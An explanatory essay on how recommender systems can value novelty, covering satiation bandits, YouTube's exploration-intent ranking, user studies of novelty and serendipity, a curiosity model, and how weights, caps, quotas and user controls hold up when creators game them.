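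Suppose a video, F, introduces people to bread baking. One user in 64 has seen it, which gives it six bits of novelty, and 55% of viewers complete it. Those who finish it value it at 1.5 ordinary completions, because they have found a subject they didn't know they would like. A system that counts completions shows A and B, which are worth 1.3, although B and F would be worth 0.7 + 0.55 × 1.5 = 1.525. Exploration can't reveal F's extra value, because the log records a completion of F as 1, like any other. With a novelty weight of 0.05 per bit, however, F scores 0.85, level with B and ahead of A (0.65) and C (0.70), so the system shows B and F.

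This argument assumes both that users want novelty and that the measured reward misses part of what they want. One can be true without the other, as in the case of boredom.

### Boredom as part of the reward

People enjoy many things less with repetition and more again after a break. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, build this into a bandit problem. Leaving out random noise, each option has a level of satiation that rises when the system shows it and fades when it does not:

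satiation(t) = ρ · [satiation(t − 1) + shown(t − 1)]

reward(t) = base reward − κ · satiation(t)

Here "shown" is 1 if the system chose the option at that step and 0 otherwise. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how long satiation lasts, and κ sets how much it reduces the reward.

Let A, B and C now be series instead of single videos, competing for one place in one user's feed, with ρ = 0.5 and κ = 0.4. If the system always shows B, B's completion rate falls from 70% to 50%, 40% and 35%, and levels off near 30%. A system that predicts these changes and shows whatever the user is most likely to complete next starts with B, switches to A and then keeps alternating between them. The average completion rate settles at about 52%. C never appears, because even an overplayed B has a higher completion rate than C's 20%.

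This variety comes from a better prediction of completions. Obscurity earns nothing, so a creator gains nothing by uploading more series like C.

Liu and colleagues prove that if all options have the same base reward, ρ and κ, the best policy is to cycle through them in order. The greedy rule does this without needing any of the three values. When options differ, the greedy rule can earn less than the best policy. In a three-step version of their example, a favourite is worth 1.75 when fresh and an alternative is worth 1. With ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the greedy rule shows the favourite twice, for 1.75 and 1.25, and then gets 1 from either option, a total of 4. Showing the alternative in the middle gives the favourite time to recover and yields 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25.

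A real system also has to learn how quickly each user gets bored. Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that shows each option repeatedly, estimates the satiation formula from the responses and then uses it to plan recommendations. This is exploration for learning, and its drawback is that the repetition needed to estimate the formula bores users a little.

The model explains variety better than discovery, because a rested favourite is almost as good as new and a system could rotate the same dozen series forever. Liu and colleagues note that marketing researchers have often explained brand switching differently, by supposing that people enjoy the change itself. Some of that enjoyment will show up in completions, and a model that uses the user's recent history can learn to predict that part. Only the part that doesn't show up in the measured reward, like the extra half-completion from F,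 needs a separate term.

### Choosing one video from a page

Counting only the items users consume can also favour variety. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) starts from the fact that people typically look through a list and use only the best few items. Suppose someone wants to watch one video tonight, with a 60% chance that she is in the mood for chess and a 40% chance that she wants cooking. Recommending two chess videos gives a higher expected number of matches than recommending one of each (1.2 compared with 1.0), but there is a 40% chance that neither suits her. The mixed pair always includes a suitable video. The paper shows that maximising the expected value of the few items a user consumes often favours diverse lists, while maximising the total value of every item on the list favours uniform ones.

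Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, apply similar reasoning to YouTube's landing page. A model estimates whether a user currently wants a creator she has never watched or one she already knows. The system then fills the page from the top, choosing for each position the video with the highest value of

quality score · (probability that the video satisfies the user, given her likely intents)^γ,

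where γ sets the strength of the adjustment. After placing a video, the system updates its beliefs as if the user had seen it and passed over it. If it put the chance that she wants someone new at 60%, and such a user would enjoy the chosen video half the time, the chance drops to 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The next place is then more likely to go to a familiar creator. (This calculation uses Bayes' rule directly. Taken literally, the simplified formulas in the paper would leave the chance at 60%.)

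In the live test, YouTube's measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.09% and the number of daily users by 0.05%. The control system already included a novelty treatment similar to the one that produced Chen and colleagues' gains in live tests. The new method mainly improved the timing of novel recommendations. For pages around the 80th percentile of predicted interest in exploring, it showed about as many videos from unfamiliar creators as the control system did, but users watched 4% more of them. When predicted interest was low, it showed fewer. A user's predicted interest varied over the day but stayed fairly stable from one day to the next.

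Wang and colleagues also varied γ from 0.005 to 0.04. As γ increased, novelty and diversity rose and relevance fell throughout, but the number of daily users peaked at about 0.02. A system rewarded for novelty would have raised γ past that value. Because the results come from comparisons on a live platform, they are good evidence that people want novelty in limited amounts.

Daily use is still a measure of engagement, and the company's enjoyment score mixes time spent with surveys and checks on content quality. The intent model also learns from behaviour alone. It treats anyone who watches an unfamiliar creator as having wanted one, so it could misclassify a response to shocking content or thumbnails as a wish to explore.

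### Surveys of novel recommendations

People often rate novel recommendations poorly when researchers ask them directly. In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014) had users compare film recommendations from different algorithms. Satisfaction fell with novelty and rose with diversity. A passage quoted by Caulfield (2016) in *The Recommender's Paradox* adds that novelty's negative effect was particularly strong on first impressions, and appeared even though the researchers had limited how obscure the films could be. However, the participants were judging lists and might have felt differently after watching the films.

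*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), a field experiment, found no significant link between novelty ratings and satisfaction. The estimated coefficient was 0.144, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.65, which doesn't rule out an effect in either direction.

Interviews suggest why the results vary. Users in *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) complained that recommenders bored them by repeatedly showing similar items. But some wanted novelty to stay "within the scope of interests", and some thought lists were messy when they merely covered many categories. Similarly, when 50 film fans rated recommendations in *Challenging the Long Tail Recommendation* (2012), one algorithm found plenty of films they had never heard of, but these didn't suit their tastes very well.

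Unfamiliar items satisfy users more when they fit their tastes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, surveyed more than 3,000 users. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an overview of the field, reports that a large user study on a shopping platform found serendipity more important for satisfaction than novelty or diversity alone.

Serendipity is hard to capture in a formula. Chen (2019) compared 23 published metrics with the perceptions of over 10,000 users of a Chinese shopping app. Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, write that such proxy metrics often fail to match what users perceive. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) instead trains a language model to match human judgements of serendipity. In a live test on the shopping app Taobao, the share of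 serendipitous items shown rose by 5.7%, while clicks on them rose by 29.56% and purchases by 27.6%. Overall revenue hardly changed, so the extra purchases may largely have replaced others.

### Curiosity at a moderate distance

Li and Tuzhilin offer an explanation of why novelty attracts people in some cases and puts them off in others. Their measure is

curiosity = k · exp(−[g − τ · (1 − k)]² / 2σ²).

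The gap g is the distance between an item and what the user knows, and k, between 0 and 1, is how much she already knows about similar items. The number τ is the size of gap she has recently been used to, and σ sets how quickly curiosity falls on either side of its peak. With τ = 4, σ = 1.2 and k = 0.5, curiosity peaks at 0.5 for a gap of 2 and drops to about 0.002 for a gap of 6. When k is zero, curiosity is zero for any gap, so random filler about a subject the user knows nothing about scores zero, even though it could have the highest possible self-information.

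To test the measure, Li and Tuzhilin asked 300 people to rate 15 films each and kept the 283 who passed an attention check. Reported curiosity was close to the minimum of 1 on a seven-point scale for films unlike anything the participants knew (1.41) and for a film as similar as possible to one they had loved (1.48), but higher for films in between. Perceived novelty correlated negatively with curiosity (−0.36), but this reflects the deliberate inclusion of films very unlike those participants knew, so it doesn't show that novelty would put people off in an ordinary feed.

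The curiosity measure correlated with the reported ratings at 0.636 when the researchers used the gaps they had designed into the selection. With gaps calculated by a model, which a platform would have to use, the correlation was 0.598. Three simpler measures of surprise or variety-seeking reached 0.589 to 0.611. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall of curiosity than for this particular formula.

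Li and Tuzhilin then ran a month-long live test in 2021 with 516,201 users of an Asian video platform. Adding curiosity to the relevance score raised the click rate by 2.75 percentage points and the rate of finished videos by 1.97 points. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes (about 43 seconds) per recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with the other two results. The average video lasted about three minutes, so 2.75 extra clicks per hundred recommendations would add only about five seconds per recommendation. The rest would have to come from people watching much more of the videos they would have clicked anyway.

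The effect on clicks was larger for users with longer viewing histories. It was 13.8 points lower for users over 60 than for users who gave no age, and Li and Tuzhilin conclude that the method can backfire with people who prefer familiar content. They recorded only engagement, so the test can't show whether viewers were glad they had followed their curiosity.

The system weights curiosity separately for each user, based on how much it has increased her past engagement beyond what relevance predicts. The weight is zero if curiosity has made no difference. This makes the term partly a correction to the engagement forecast, although the platform still chooses an overall weight for curiosity. The measure doesn't account for quality, so creators could exploit it. A careless chess video at the right distance would get as high a curiosity score as a good lecture. Li and Tuzhilin mention headlines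 that withhold a story's key fact as a known way to exploit curiosity.

### When more novelty stops helping

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* looks for the point at which more novelty or diversity stops benefiting a user. The researchers ran four standard recommenders on two public datasets, MovieLens-1M (about a million film ratings from 6,040 users) and Last.fm (19 million plays by 1,000 listeners). They grouped the results by how evenly the recommendations were spread across kinds of content, and measured benefit mainly by how often the recommended list included the item the user chose next.

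On Last.fm, this hit rate fell steadily for one model as recommendations became more varied. For another, it rose at first, then levelled off and fluctuated. The curves for MovieLens were flatter, and early gains soon faded. Users with short histories tended to reach the saturation point sooner.

These results are weak evidence about what people want. The logs contain choices that people made without seeing these recommendations, so an unfamiliar film that a user would have loved counts as a miss. The researchers also relied on differences in novelty that arose within each model's recommendations, rather than varying novelty deliberately.

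The finding about short histories is also weakened by how the study defines a user's saturation point, which is the first step where the hit rate fails to rise. If the differences between steps were pure noise, about half of all users would seem saturated at the first step, and short histories produce the noisiest averages. The live tests on YouTube and the Asian platform better support the study's general conclusions that the benefit of novelty has a limit and that it differs between users.

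### Weights, caps and quotas

Even when users do want novelty, creators can game the formula that represents that want. In the two-place feed, the designers now aim to serve people who value each completion of F at 1.5 and every other completion at 1. The system knows every completion rate. The last two columns show what happens when creators upload a stream of new filler items, each with a 20% completion rate and 29.9 bits of novelty.

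| Method | Feed before | Value to users | Feed after | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions only | A and B | 1.3 | A and B | 1.3 |
| Weight of 0.05 per bit | B and F | 1.525 | two new filler videos | 0.4 |
| Same weight, capped at five bits | B and F | 1.525 | B and F | 1.525 |
| One place reserved for videos above five bits | B and F | 1.525 | B and F | 1.525 |
| Value measured directly | B and F | 1.525 | B and F | 1.525 |

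Users want F as much as before, but the weighted sum gives them filler because it rewards obscurity, when users wanted a subject they would enjoy discovering. With a smaller weight, between 0.010 and just under 0.015 per bit, the system shows B and F and keeps the new filler out. But designers would have to find this narrow range without knowing how much users value F, and the range changes whenever the catalogue changes.

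With a cap, a video gets no extra reward for being more obscure than F, so F ranks higher because of its higher completion rate. But a cap on each video doesn't limit how many unfamiliar videos appear in a feed. If users enjoy one discovery per session but not ten, the system also needs to limit the total novelty it rewards per session. The curiosity formula goes further than a cap by reducing the reward once an item is too distant.

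A quota guarantees a fixed amount of novelty however much value is lost, whereas a weight sets how much value the system will give up for each unit of novelty and lets the amount vary. In the table, the quota works because the system fills the reserved place with the qualifying video that most people complete. Without F, the system would have to show C or new filler beside B, and the value would fall to 0.9, well below the 1.3 from A and B. A quota also applies when a user doesn't want to explore. Still, it limits filler to the reserved place.

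Creators can exploit a quota by qualifying for it with little effort. If "unfamiliar" means a creator the user has never watched, as it does in YouTube's intent model, a creator could open a second channel and count as unfamiliar again. Shock content like video E is harder to stop, because videos with high completion rates still have an advantage under caps and quotas.

### Letting users decide

A recommender could let users choose how much novelty they want. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) proposes a way to do this for films. The system groups films by their descriptions and reserves a share of the list for groups the user rarely watches. The user can adjust this share.

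Bianchi tested the idea on 300 simulated users. A language model received each user's viewing history and chose between a list with exploration and one without. Up to two-thirds of the items in the exploratory lists came from less familiar groups.

| Films in the history | Films in the list | Share preferring exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 48.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 37.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 72.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 60.8% |

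The preference for exploration after longer histories matches the live curiosity test, but it came from simulated users, who only compared the control's two settings and didn't operate it themselves. Both kinds of list were also poor, since at most 3% of them contained a film that the real person behind the history had later rated highly, compared with 65% to 80% of a standard recommender's lists. Bianchi acknowledges that the system hardly ranks individual films within a group, so a reserved place could easily go to a film of little interest to the user.

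In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) studied a related control that let real users switch between recommenders. A quarter of them used it, and most of those tried a few options and then settled on one. If a novelty control worked the same way, the default setting would still determine what most people saw.

A control also doesn't improve the formula behind it. If it sets the weight on self-information, a user who asks for more discovery gets filler and will probably turn the control back down. The platform could then wrongly conclude that she dislikes novelty. But she can at least reduce the filler herself, which she couldn't do if the designers had fixed the weight for everyone.

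### Measuring satisfaction instead

Asking users how satisfied they are would make a separate novelty term unnecessary if their answers captured the value of discovery. F would score well because people were glad to have found it. But answers are scarce, as at Kuaishou, and may come too early, since a person may not know for weeks whether a baking video has given her a new hobby.

Li and colleagues tested their questionnaire model on 5.1% of live traffic for seven days, and *Uncertainty as Remedy* also tested its correction on live traffic for seven days. Both report gains in retention and viewing time, but a week is too short to show whether people eventually tire of a feed.

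YouTube measures discovery more closely, and with less effort, by counting how often users return to a creator who was new to them. These visits increased in the intent experiment. Randomly chosen videos would score poorly on this measure because viewers have to choose the same creator again, but a channel that posts something new and shocking every day could still score well.
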